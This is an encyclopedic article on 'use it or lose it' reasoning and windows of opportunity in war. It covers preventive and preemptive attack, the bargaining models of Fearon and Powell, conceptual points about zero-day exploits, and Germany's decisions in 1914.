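# Windows of opportunity and the "use it or lose it" dynamic in arms races and cyber conflict

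## What the "use it or lose it" argument claims

"Use it or lose it" is an argument about why conflicts start when they do. A government or army that expects to lose an advantage over a rival may prefer fighting now to fighting a year later, even if it would otherwise consider the fight a bad idea. Historians have explained wars this way since antiquity. Nuclear strategists took up the argument in the 1950s, when American bombers stood on airfields that a Soviet attack might destroy. Writers on security now apply it to secret software flaws and the race to build advanced AI.

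### Windows, prevention and preemption

A *window of opportunity* is a period in which a side holds an advantage it expects to lose. For the weaker side, the same period is a *window of vulnerability*, in which it is exposed but expects to be safer afterward. In 1955 Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of Czech arms. Until those weapons were in service, Israel had a window of opportunity and Egypt had a window of vulnerability.

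A *preventive attack* is one that a side makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. A *preemptive attack* is one that a side makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classifies Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as preventive and its 1967 attack as preemptive. Jack Levy points out in *Preventive War* that preemptors do not want war but think they have no choice, while preventers want a war soon because they fear a worse one later. Real decisions often mix the two motives. In 1967, Israeli officers also had a preventive reason to attack, because they expected the war to do Israel more harm with each day that Arab armies gathered on the border.

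Each kind of attack is linked to a different quantity. A *power shift* is the expected change, from one period to the next, in a side's chance of winning a war. If a country would have a 60 per cent chance of winning this year and a 45 per cent chance next year, the shift is 15 percentage points. A *first-strike advantage* is the difference between a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if the enemy does. A country with a 60 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if the enemy does has a first-strike advantage of 20 percentage points.

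A power shift gives only the declining side a reason to hurry, since the rising side does better by waiting, but a first-strike advantage gives both sides a reason. As Van Evera notes, if one side gains by moving first, the other gains by denying it the chance. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces both kinds of attack to large and rapid changes in power. Such changes can wreck a deal that both sides prefer to war, because nobody can hold the stronger side to it later.

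An advantage can run out because a rival grows stronger, because the tool decays, or because the rival can destroy the tool first. People describe all three as "use it or lose it," which obscures how little their remedies have in common.

### A rival that grows stronger

The oldest version of the argument concerns Athens and Sparta. In his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 edition), Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athenian power alarmed Sparta and that this "made war inevitable". He considered this the real cause of the war, rather than the quarrels that each side gave as its reason for fighting.

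Thucydides's own narrative includes Athens's growing power and Sparta's alarm, but it is more complicated than that sentence. Athens built its empire over about fifty years, and for most of that time the Spartans did almost nothing because, he says, they were slow to go to war and had wars of their own at home. They acted only once Athens had begun to encroach on their alliance. When the allies met to vote, the Corinthians, who pressed hard for war, were optimistic about the odds. They argued that if Athens survived a first defeat at sea, Sparta's side would have time to practise until it matched Athenian seamanship. So at least one party to the decision thought that time would favour Sparta's side once the fighting had begun.

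For Levy, the logic that leads from this kind of fear to war is "better now than later", and it gets stronger as the expected shift in power gets larger, faster and more lasting. A fast shift strengthens it partly by leaving less time to find an alternative to war. Permanence matters because a state can wait out a temporary weakness. Levy thinks Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s chiefly because British leaders expected Germany's gain to be temporary. He also singles out shifts in which a rival crosses a threshold, above all by acquiring nuclear weapons, since even a modest programme can then change how much a state would lose in a war.

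"Window" has been used to mean a passing advantage since the 1970s, and scholars began to discuss windows as a cause of war in the 1980s. Van Evera's general hypothesis is that larger shifts in the balance of strength between states make war more likely. A declining state may attack early, but it may also bargain more recklessly because its leaders are less afraid of an immediate war. It has less reason to accept a settlement, because the rising state may break its promises once it is strong. It also hurries negotiations. Van Evera's examples of talks that ended too soon include those between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, which Stalin cut short by attacking.

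Van Evera qualifies his own hypothesis by adding that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". According to MIT's summary of his book *Causes of War*, most of the conditions he studied seldom exist today, but policymakers often believe they do, and these mistaken beliefs have helped cause many modern wars. A government that wrongly thinks its time is running out behaves as it would if the belief were true, so leaders' expectations matter more in judging a case than what the balance of forces would in fact have been.

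Levy lists allies, more arms and economic recovery as remedies that make the future less frightening for a declining state. A promise by the rising state could also help, if someone could enforce it. Preventive war appeals to the declining state because it attacks the source of the shift directly, but it is a gamble, and Bismarck compared it to suicide for fear of death.

### A weapon the enemy can destroy first

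Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the weapons that deter an attack are the ones that would still work after it. In the 1950s the United States relied on the bombers of Strategic Air Command for retaliation. Many commentators thought that was enough, because neither country would dare to start a war if both had hydrogen bombs, and the exact numbers hardly mattered. A journalist had claimed that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if each bomber were in a strong shelter at a separate site, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. The real bombers were also usually on the ground, where they were vulnerable. The public record showed that they flew an average of 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, although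 many people believed that a third of them were in the air at any moment.

Wohlstetter mainly feared that a vulnerable force would tempt the enemy to attack. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that a vulnerable bomber force was "an urgent invitation". The owner is also under pressure to use the force early, because weapons that may soon be destroyed are worth most if used before then.

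In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined the idea that when both sides feel this pressure, and each knows that the other feels it, their fears might multiply one another. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), first published in 1960, where it opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot in self-defence, because he thinks the other is about to shoot or because he thinks the other expects him to.

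Schelling's burglar example is better remembered than the analysis that follows it, which is more reassuring. He gave each side a fixed probability of attacking without good reason, through madness, error or a hidden desire for war, and assumed that both sides knew both probabilities. The fears did not build on one another as he had expected. Both sides attacked if either probability was high enough by itself to justify a first strike; otherwise both held back, and further layers of suspicion changed nothing. In his numerical example the threshold was one half, so both sides held back when each probability was one in five, and both attacked when either was four in five. Fears build on one another only if people attack out of nervousness rather than calculation, because each side's fear then makes it more dangerous to the other.

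Van Evera calls reciprocal fear the common way of stating the problem but the least realistic, because in his reading of history it "almost never happens". He suggests that states seldom see themselves as threats, so they seldom imagine that others are afraid of them. He does accept plain preemption, where one side simply expects an attack and tries to strike first.

The remedy is to make the weapons hard to destroy. Schelling wanted both countries to have shelter, dispersal, concealment and missiles on submarines, because an enemy whose weapons are safe has no need to fire them early. He also concluded from a simple model that larger forces on both sides make a first strike harder, which upset the usual idea of disarmament. In the model, a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country owns 200, the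 attacker must fire slightly more than 200. If it owns 400, the attacker needs over 800, and if it owns 800, over 2,400. Schelling also thought a side might gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the enemy, or by paying for the enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

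Wohlstetter observed that every extra base is expensive for the defender to build and run, while the attacker can counter it with one more weapon. Still, better engineering and more spending can reduce the vulnerability. By contrast, hiding Israel's aircraft in 1956 would not have stopped Czech arms from reaching Egypt.

### A tool that stops working by itself

Secret software flaws added a different kind of expiry to the argument. Some mistakes in programs let an outsider do things the computer's owner never allowed, such as reading files or giving commands. A *zero-day* is a flaw of this kind that the program's maker does not know about and that has no fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. An *exploit* is a working method of using a flaw to enter or damage a system. A *patch* is the maker's fix, and it protects only the machines where someone installs it. *Access*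 is a hidden foothold that an intruder has already gained inside a target's network.

An exploit and the access gained with it can expire separately. A patch closes the flaw and makes the exploit useless, but an intruder who got in last month may still be inside. Defenders may also find and remove an intruder without learning which flaw let them in.

A zero-day can lose its value without any hostile act. The software's maker may find the flaw during routine work, a researcher may report it, or the target may replace the program for reasons unrelated to security. The holder feels some pressure to use the flaw while it still works, and the best moment depends on how long it would last unused and how long it would last once used. But the stakes are usually lower than in the older cases, where a state that waited could face a stronger enemy army or lose the forces that protect it from attack.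 A state that loses an exploit only returns to the position it was in before it found one.

Another difference is that Israel could hope in 1956 to destroy the weapons that were about to shift the balance. Using an exploit does not stop it from decaying and may speed the decay, because the victim can study the attack. The holder's natural remedy is to replace it with a second flaw, another way in, or a plan that needs neither. Access is more like Schelling's bombers, because a defender who suspects an intruder can search for him and remove him, perhaps during a crisis.

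### A strong claim and a weak one

The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the danger of conflict is greatest when a side expects its advantage to erode. If so, attacks should cluster in these periods, and governments that see a window closing should usually attack before it closes. In the weak version, expected erosion is one incentive among several. It may tip a decision, but only when combined with other factors, such as good odds of winning now, a belief that war is coming anyway, or a lack of allies.

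Levy reads the record as favouring the weak claim. He can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war. Even in 1956, he argues, other conditions contributed, including Israel's belief that a second round of war was inevitable and its failure to obtain arms from France or the United States. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller likewise found that power shifts have only sometimes ended in war. He also argued that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks that claim is too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states.

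A list of wars in which someone said "now or never" cannot settle the matter, because it leaves out the windows that closed without a war. The quotation itself isn't proof either, since a leader who wants war for other reasons can use the closing window as a justification. A case supports the strong claim if the leaders expected to lose their advantage, attacked for that reason, and would probably have held back had they expected to keep it. A case in which a government saw a window and chose not to use it counts against the strong claim. The weak claim is compatible with such a case, but unless its defenders say in advance which other conditions must be present, almost any outcome will fit it.

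## The game theory of a shrinking advantage

A declining state's fear of the future doesn't by itself explain a war, because its rising rival has good reason to offer it concessions to avoid being attacked while still weak. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) complained that most accounts of preventive war don't address what stops the two sides from making a deal. His answer, which Powell later simplified and extended, is the standard formal version of the "use it or lose it" argument.

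### Why some deal always beats a war

In Fearon's illustration, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Uneven odds change which splits are acceptable, but such splits still exist. If one side had a 70 per cent chance of winning, it would insist on at least $50 and its rival on at least $10. That leaves $40 to bargain over, which equals the combined cost of the war to both sides.

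One objection is that some prizes, such as a throne or a holy place, cannot be split. Fearon accepted this as a logical possibility but thought it rare in practice, since states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. Powell rejected the objection altogether, because two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize. States have no court to enforce the result, as companies do when they settle a dispute by arbitration.

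Fearon concludes that rational governments fail to reach a deal for one of two reasons. The first is that they may know different things and have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, Japan understood the balance of forces in East Asia much better than Russia did, but it could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. The second is a *commitment problem*, meaning that nobody could hold one of them to the deal later. A closing window is a commitment problem, so two governments can fight even if they agree exactly on who would win today and who would win next year.

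Powell thinks that ignorance and bluffing alone explain too little about why wars start. British leaders became more willing to fight Hitler as they became more certain of his aims. If uncertainty about those aims had caused the war of 1939, learning more about them should have brought Britain closer to a settlement.

### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

In Powell's version of the model, two states divide a pie of size 1 every year. They value next year's pie at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of this year's. If δ is 0.95, getting the whole pie every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20 pies, today.

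The rising state would win a war this year with probability *p*. From next year on, its chance would be *p* + Δ, where Δ is the power shift. The winner of a war takes the whole pie from then on, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of every year's pie. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If it keeps the peace, the most that its rival can hand over this year is the entire pie. From next year, the rising state could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) of a pie each year by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The declining state keeps the rest at best, and the most it can expect from peace is

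1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

It fights if the first amount is larger than the second. When both states care about the future almost as much as the present, δ is close to 1 and a single year's pie hardly matters. Most of the terms then cancel, and the condition for war becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting at this year's odds instead of next year's, and the right side is what the war destroys.

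Suppose the rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning now, war destroys a fifth of the pie, and δ is 0.95. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 20, or 11.2 pies, to the declining state. If the rising state's chance is about to jump by 40 points, to 70 per cent, it will demand 0.56 of the pie every year from then on. Even if it offers the declining state this year's whole pie, peace is worth only 9.36 pies to the declining state, which therefore attacks. If the jump is only 20 points, the rising state will demand 0.40 a year, peace is worth up to 12.4 pies, and a deal is possible. The declining state prefers war once the shift exceeds about 28 points.

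Even with the 40-point jump, both states would prefer some deals to war. For example, they could agree that the declining state gets 60 per cent of the pie forever. That would be worth 12 pies to the declining state, against 11.2 from war, and 8 pies to the rising state, against 4.8 from war. But a year later the rising state could get 11.2 pies by fighting, so it would no longer accept terms worth 8. The declining state can foresee this, so it would give no weight to the rising state's promise to keep the deal.

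Neither state is deceitful or unusually greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect a later attack; it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, Iraq would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the country because Americans relied on oil.

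The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to attack now. But it cannot bind itself this way, because next year giving in will be the better choice.

### What makes a shift dangerous

The rising state's present chance of winning, *p*, does not appear in the condition for patient states. With δ at 0.95, it changes the break-even shift only slightly, from about 27 points if the rising state starts with a 10 per cent chance to about 29 if it starts with 50 per cent. A large lead is therefore not dangerous in itself. A state with a 90 per cent chance of victory has no reason to hurry if it expects to keep that chance, but a state with even odds may attack if it expects them to fall to one in five. Researchers who want to test the argument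 statistically need to measure expected change rather than current strength.

The cost of war matters a great deal. The table gives the smallest shift that rules out every peaceful deal between very patient states.

| Share of the pie that war destroys | Shift above which war is certain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points, so no possible shift is enough |

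Once war destroys half the pie, even a jump from no chance of victory to complete certainty would not be enough. But *d* stands for a permanent loss, so a war has to be very destructive to reach that level. A war that halved the pie for ten years, followed by a full recovery, would destroy about 4 of the 20 pies in the example, which is equivalent to a *d* of only 0.2.

The table also assumes that the declining state gets the best terms its rival could credibly offer. This is true in Powell's version, where the declining state makes the offers after the shift and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival just enough to prevent a war. Under Fearon's assumption, the declining state would keep only 0.40 of the pie each year after a 20-point shift, instead of 0.60. Peace would be worth 8.6 pies to it rather than 12.4,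 so it would attack. A shift of only 3 points would be enough to make it attack, and 7 points would be enough even if war destroyed half the pie.

So Powell's inequality identifies shifts so large that no form of bargaining can prevent war. Smaller shifts are safe only if the declining state can expect a fair share of what is saved by avoiding war. The comforting conclusion about very destructive wars therefore holds only if the rising state will not take as much as it can from its rival.

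Speed matters because the rising state can compensate its rival only with benefits that arrive before it becomes strong, and a slow shift gives it more of these to hand over. Fearon and Powell therefore emphasise shifts that are both large and rapid, but *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) shows that fairly slow shifts can also cause war if they persist.

The same is true of the running example with Powell's more generous terms. If the 40-point shift takes four years, at 10 points a year, no single step would cause a war by itself. But the declining state looks ahead to all four, and the most it can expect from peace is 10.9 pies, less than the 11.2 it expects from war. If the shift takes five years, peace is worth up to 11.3 pies and a deal becomes possible.

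Krainin's analysis also implies that a power shift may cause a war only after a delay. If the odds will stay level for nine years and then change all at once, the declining state loses nothing by waiting until just before the change, and both states avoid the damage of war in the meantime. This makes the theory harder to test, because a long peace during a foreseeable decline could mean either that the decline was harmless or that the dangerous part had not yet come.

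### First strikes and other disappearing advantages

Fearon compares the problem of preemption to the one facing two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who is killed cannot retaliate later.

In Powell's notation, a state wins with probability *p* + *f* if it attacks first and *p* − *f* if its enemy does, so the first-strike advantage is 2*f*. To keep both states from attacking, a settlement must give one of them at least (p + f)(1 − d) of the pie and the other at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). These two shares add up to more than the whole pie when

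2f(1 − d) > d.

This is the condition for preventive war with 2*f* in place of Δ. Powell explains that a state that decides to negotiate also gives its enemy the chance to strike first, so restraint itself immediately shifts power to the enemy.

Suppose a war between two equally strong states would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If striking first gives no advantage, both would accept any division that gives each between 40 and 60 per cent. If each would win 60 per cent of the time by striking first and 40 per cent by striking second, the range shrinks to between 48 and 52 per cent. If the odds are 65 and 35, each side demands at least 52 per cent and no stable division exists.

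Fearon doubts that real states have faced a case as extreme as the last one. If the advantage of surprise were so great that someone would always attack, the two states could hardly have lived in peace with the same weapons the year before. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals, which makes bluffing or an awkward dispute more likely to end in war. He also distinguishes better odds for the attacker from other things called an offensive advantage. For example, weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely can make governments more cautious, because losing would be so much worse.

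Powell generalises both kinds of attack in one rule. Let *B* be the total value of what the two sides are dividing, now and in the future, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and the declining side can each secure by fighting. War follows if

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side is the growth in what the rising state can take by force, and the right side is what the two states together save by not fighting. In the running example, peace saves 4 of the 20 pies. A 40-point shift adds 5.84 pies to what the rising state can take by force, which is more than 4, so there is war. A 20-point shift adds only 2.8 pies, which is less than peace saves.

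Powell applies the same logic to coups and civil wars, where factions cannot bind themselves either. It also covers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. Fearon later found that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance only slightly, because the stronger side can then take what it wants a little at a time. Powell calculates that if war destroys a share d of the stakes, a single concession has to change the odds of winning by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, that is 25 percentage points, far more than most rivers or hills would change the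 odds.

The shrinking advantage may also belong to a government rather than a country. Suppose that a ruling faction has an even chance of staying in office if it accepts a settlement and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war, and that whoever is out of office gets a tenth of the country's share. The country would win the war 70 per cent of the time, and the war would again destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. A united country would settle for 56 per cent, and its opponent would concede up to 76 per cent. But the faction would demand at least 92 per cent, which is more than the opponent would concede. It goes to war because its opponents at home cannot commit to giving it a larger share once they are in power.

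Some wars that look preventive don't require a shift in power. Powell points out that deterring a rival indefinitely costs money every year. A state may attack to end that expense, even if it expects to keep its advantage for as long as it keeps paying.

### Giving up some of the new strength

In the basic model, the rising state can offer only shares of the pie, and its growth is taken as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that states also negotiate over troops, weapons and territory, which determine who would win a war. A rising state that cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is strong could instead agree to give up some of that strength. Fearon had mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux proved that war never occurs in a two-period model where states can divide the sources of power as freely as the pie. The result holds however large or fast the shift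 in power would otherwise have been.

The running example shows why the rising state might agree. If it lets its chance of victory grow to 70 per cent, its rival attacks now, and the rising state can expect 4.8 pies. If it stops at 50 per cent, peace is possible, and its share from next year on is worth at least 7.6 pies today.

Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, the partition of Poland gave Austria territory to make up for Russia's gains. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restrained the fast-growing American fleet and led to the destruction of 15 finished and 11 unfinished ships.

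These cases show that states bargain over power, but it is less certain that the bargains prevented wars. In 1919 the American diplomat Edward House warned that relations with Britain were beginning to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the First World War, though his warning is weak evidence that the United States and Britain would have fought. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the visible cases suggest, because a government that expects a hostile reaction may never build the fleet. This is plausible but very hard to check.

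Chadefaux sets out several limits to this remedy. Some capabilities cannot be divided. A country either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, so giving it up may be too large a concession for that country, while keeping it may be too large a threat to its rival. The rising state may also value the source of the shift for its own sake. China might scrap some ships to reassure its neighbours, but it is unlikely to give up economic growth, which can pay for new ships later. A rising government that cares less about the future than its rival does will be reluctant to make large sacrifices now for a long peace. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have studied a further difficulty, which arises when a state can arm in secret.

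### Borrowing against the future

A rising state that cannot pay enough today may still expect a large income later. In the example with the 40-point shift, the declining state needs 1.84 pies more than this year's whole pie to make peace worthwhile. The rising state can expect a peaceful future worth 10.64 pies, so it would gladly pay if it could. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang propose in *War with Sovereign Debt* that it could borrow the shortfall. In their illustration, a state that will have even odds after the shift has a future worth about nine pies today. A model that ignores credit would therefore leave out about nine-tenths of what the state could offer.

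Credit makes some wars avoidable, but lenders charge interest and worry about default. The risk of default is greatest when a shift in power is unlikely but would be very large. If a weapons programme has a one in ten chance of transforming the balance of power, a rival may fear it enough to attack, but the state developing it will probably never gain the strength to repay a loan. For this reason, Krainin and colleagues expect borrowing to be of little use in disputes over nuclear programmes.

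They also expect more preventive wars when interest rates are high, and point to the years before the Second World War. American lending to Europe fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, and real interest rates in the United States rose sharply early in the Depression. The timing fits, but so much else was going wrong in the 1930s that the period is weak evidence for the claim.

A more basic difficulty is that the model assumes the rising state will repay its bankers whenever it can, even though it cannot commit to paying its rival later. Krainin and colleagues call this a "stark simplification", but defend it by arguing that a state that defaults may lose access to credit it will need again. This gives the state some reason to repay, but the solution works only to the extent that the fear of losing credit deters default.

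### How fighting would solve the problem

If a commitment problem causes a war, the war should end once something removes the problem. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the problem disappears because the winner takes everything and the loser can no longer fight. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars do not end this way. Of 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991, 67 stopped short of total military victory. In those wars, both sides could have kept fighting but agreed to terms that they apparently could not have agreed to before, so any explanation of the war has to include what changed.

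Their own answer uses a model in which war is a series of battles and either side can gain by a surprise attack during peace talks. A truce holds only if each side can threaten to make such an attacker lose more than it gains. Early in the war, there is so much to win that the threat is too weak. Each battle destroys some of what the winner would get, until a surprise attack is no longer worth the risk.

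In their worked example, two equal sides each have 30 units of resources and dispute a prize worth 12. Each side loses one unit in every battle, and every battle has an 18 per cent chance of making one side collapse. If neither collapses, they make peace after twelve battles. Counting the prize, they then have 48 units between them, or 24 each. Either side would have done better to give up the prize at the start and keep its 30.

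The two sides cannot stop sooner because both want peace. From the sixth round on, a threat to fight until one side was exhausted would deter a surprise attack if both sides believed it. Neither does, because each knows the other would settle after the twelfth battle. A truce can hold only when that next chance to settle is close enough and the remaining stakes are low enough.

The example shows that fighting can solve a commitment problem without destroying either side, but it fits the record of negotiated endings less well. With an 18 per cent chance of collapse in each battle, both sides would survive all twelve battles in only about 9 per cent of wars, and the rest would end in one side's defeat. A lower risk of collapse per battle would allow more settlements, but it would also change when the two sides could stop fighting.

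Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that a theory of war must explain how fighting resolves the problem that caused it. They built their model around surprise attacks, but the requirement applies equally to a war against a rising state. A short war might resolve the problem if the rival's growing strength comes from a few weapons or factories that can be destroyed. But if it comes from a larger population and a faster-growing economy, the declining state will face the same choice again after a short war, unless it can conquer its rival or do lasting damage to the rival's growth.

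## Germany in 1914

Writers who believe that closing windows of opportunity cause wars cite Germany in 1914 more often than any other case. Europe's main land powers had formed two blocs, Germany with Austria-Hungary and France with Russia. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary took the murder as grounds for war against Serbia, which Russia protected. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, knowing that this might start a European war, and the war began within five weeks of the assassination. Historians disagree about how far the German government took that risk because it expected Russia to be too strong to fight by 1917.

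### What Berlin expected by 1917

Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 left its army unable to threaten Germany for several years, but it recovered quickly. Good harvests after 1909 filled the Russian treasury, and the government spent much of the money on arms (Stevenson 2016, *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*). A reorganisation in 1910 let the army call up its reserves faster. In 1912 Russia adopted a more aggressive war plan, and in December 1913 it agreed with France on a railway programme that would carry its troops to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. On 7 July 1914, during the July Crisis, the Russian parliament gave final approval to the "Great Programme", a four-year expansion of the army and its artillery.

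German planners also expected the armies to their west to grow stronger. France had lengthened military service from two years to three in 1913, which would strengthen its army by 1916. Belgium was about to reinforce the garrisons of Liège and Namur, two fortresses that the German army needed to seize quickly. Germany could not easily expand its own army in response. Its budget was in deficit, and it had paid for its last army law with a one-off wealth tax that passed only with Socialist votes.

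For the moment, though, the German army was in a strong position. In March 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg that Germany had largely carried out its own expansion. France's reform had temporarily weakened its army, because two-thirds of the men under arms were new recruits. This helps explain why a German general might prefer 1914 to 1916, even though the Russian railways would not be ready until later.

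It is hard to know whether the Russian programme would have worked. Cvetkovski (2014), in *Railways (Russian Empire)*, blames outside circumstances for the failure of the 1913 railway plan, and the war was the largest of these. But Russia's railways also suffered from long distances, weak industry and inconsistent policy. German planners may have overestimated how fast Russia could improve them, but even a mistaken belief could still have caused the war. In 1870 Moltke's uncle, then head of the Prussian General Staff, also thought it better to fight France at once than to wait for its army to grow. Stevenson judges that Prussia's advantage in 1870, unlike Germany's in 1914, was not shrinking.

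### What the generals and the chancellor said

The most famous document is a diary entry of 8 December 1912 by Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, who ran the Kaiser's naval office. Kaiser Wilhelm II had summoned his senior commanders after Britain warned that it would help France if Germany attacked. In the translation published by German History in Documents and Images as *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, Moltke said war was inevitable and "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the navy, wanted to postpone the war for eighteen months. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

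Müller was present and dated the entry the same day, so it is good evidence of Moltke's opinion, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan. Müller wrote that the meeting produced "almost no results", and he complained that Moltke had failed to draw the obvious conclusion and propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. In a 2014 Cambridge University Press discussion, the historian John Röhl argues that the meeting postponed the war until the summer of 1914, when Germany would have finished expanding its army and widening the Kiel canal for its largest warships. That date fits the eighteen-month delay Tirpitz wanted, but Müller recorded the delay as Tirpitz's wish rather than as a decision, and the chancellor was absent.

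By the spring of 1914 Moltke was more insistent. According to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, he told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany had to wage a preventive war while it "could still more or less pass the test". The wording comes from Jagow's recollection, not an official minute, but it is consistent with what Moltke told others.

Bethmann took a different view only weeks before the crisis. Count Lerchenfeld, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, described a conversation with him in a letter of 4 June, written the day after they spoke and published by Dirr (1925) in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*. Lerchenfeld remarked that the right moment for the preventive war that many officers wanted had already passed. Bethmann agreed and said that Germany's chances had been best in 1905. He added that the Kaiser had never waged a preventive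 war and never would. He also rejected the hope, common among conservatives, that a war would restore order at home, because he expected it to strengthen the Social Democrats and bring down several thrones. The letter predates the murder in Sarajevo, so Bethmann had no July decisions to defend when he spoke.

On 31 July, with war almost certain, Lerchenfeld reported that Moltke had said months earlier that such a favourable moment would not return in the foreseeable future. Moltke's reasons were Germany's better artillery, its better rifle and the poor training of French troops. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that Moltke had in mind an immediate military advantage, chiefly over France. None of his three reasons concerned how strong Russia would become.

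Bethmann later came close to admitting a preventive motive. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes a conversation with Bethmann that the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann noted down in February 1918. "In a certain sense it was a preventive war," Bethmann said, recalling the generals' claim that war was "still possible without defeat, but not in two years". By then he had lost office and was tormented by the question of blame. The remark was partly an excuse, since calling the war preventive made it sound half defensive. But it was an unusual concession for the responsible minister to make, and it agrees with what the generals had said before the war.

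### From the blank cheque to war

Germany made its decisive promise early in the crisis. On 5 July an Austrian envoy asked for support in Berlin, and the Kaiser promised it even if the result was war with Russia. Historians call this the "blank cheque". According to *July Crisis 1914* (Mombauer, 2018), Bethmann calculated that Germany would fight while it could still win if Russia went to war for Serbia, and that the quarrel might break up the Franco-Russian alliance if France held Russia back. Either way, Germany would have dealt with Russia before Russia's new army was ready.

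Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Count Berchtold, used the same reasoning on 7 July. He told his fellow ministers that a war with Russia was unavoidable in the long run and that it was better to act before their enemies did. Everyone at the meeting except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, considered a purely diplomatic victory worthless and so wanted to make demands of Serbia that it would almost certainly refuse.

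Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum on 23 July, once the French president had sailed for home from a visit to Russia. Serbia accepted nearly all of it. The Kaiser now thought there was no longer any reason for war, which is evidence against the view that he was bent on one. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia anyway on 28 July. Bethmann tried to restrain Austria-Hungary only at the last minute, when he realised that Britain would probably fight, and Mombauer considers his effort late and feeble.

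### Days rather than years

In the last week of July, Germany came under a second kind of pressure. It expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to beat them one at a time. Under the Schlieffen plan, named after Moltke's predecessor, most of the army would march through Belgium, defeat France and then travel east by train to fight Russia. According to Mental Floss, Schlieffen had assumed that Russia would need six weeks to attack. Russia had since promised France that it would attack fifteen days after mobilising (ordering its reserves to report for duty).

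Every day that Russia prepared and Germany did not therefore left Germany less time to beat France. Russia began preparatory measures on 26 July, and German intelligence noticed. In a memorandum of 29 July, which German History in Documents and Images titles *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke pressed Bethmann for early mobilisation, though he accepted that this would probably bring in France.

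This was a first-strike problem, so Russia faced it as well as Germany. A defensive plan would have relieved the pressure of late July, but it would not have stopped Russia from building railways. Still, the two problems had a common source in the Schlieffen plan, which depended on a head start over Russia. The General Staff feared the new railways partly because faster Russian deployment would eliminate that head start.

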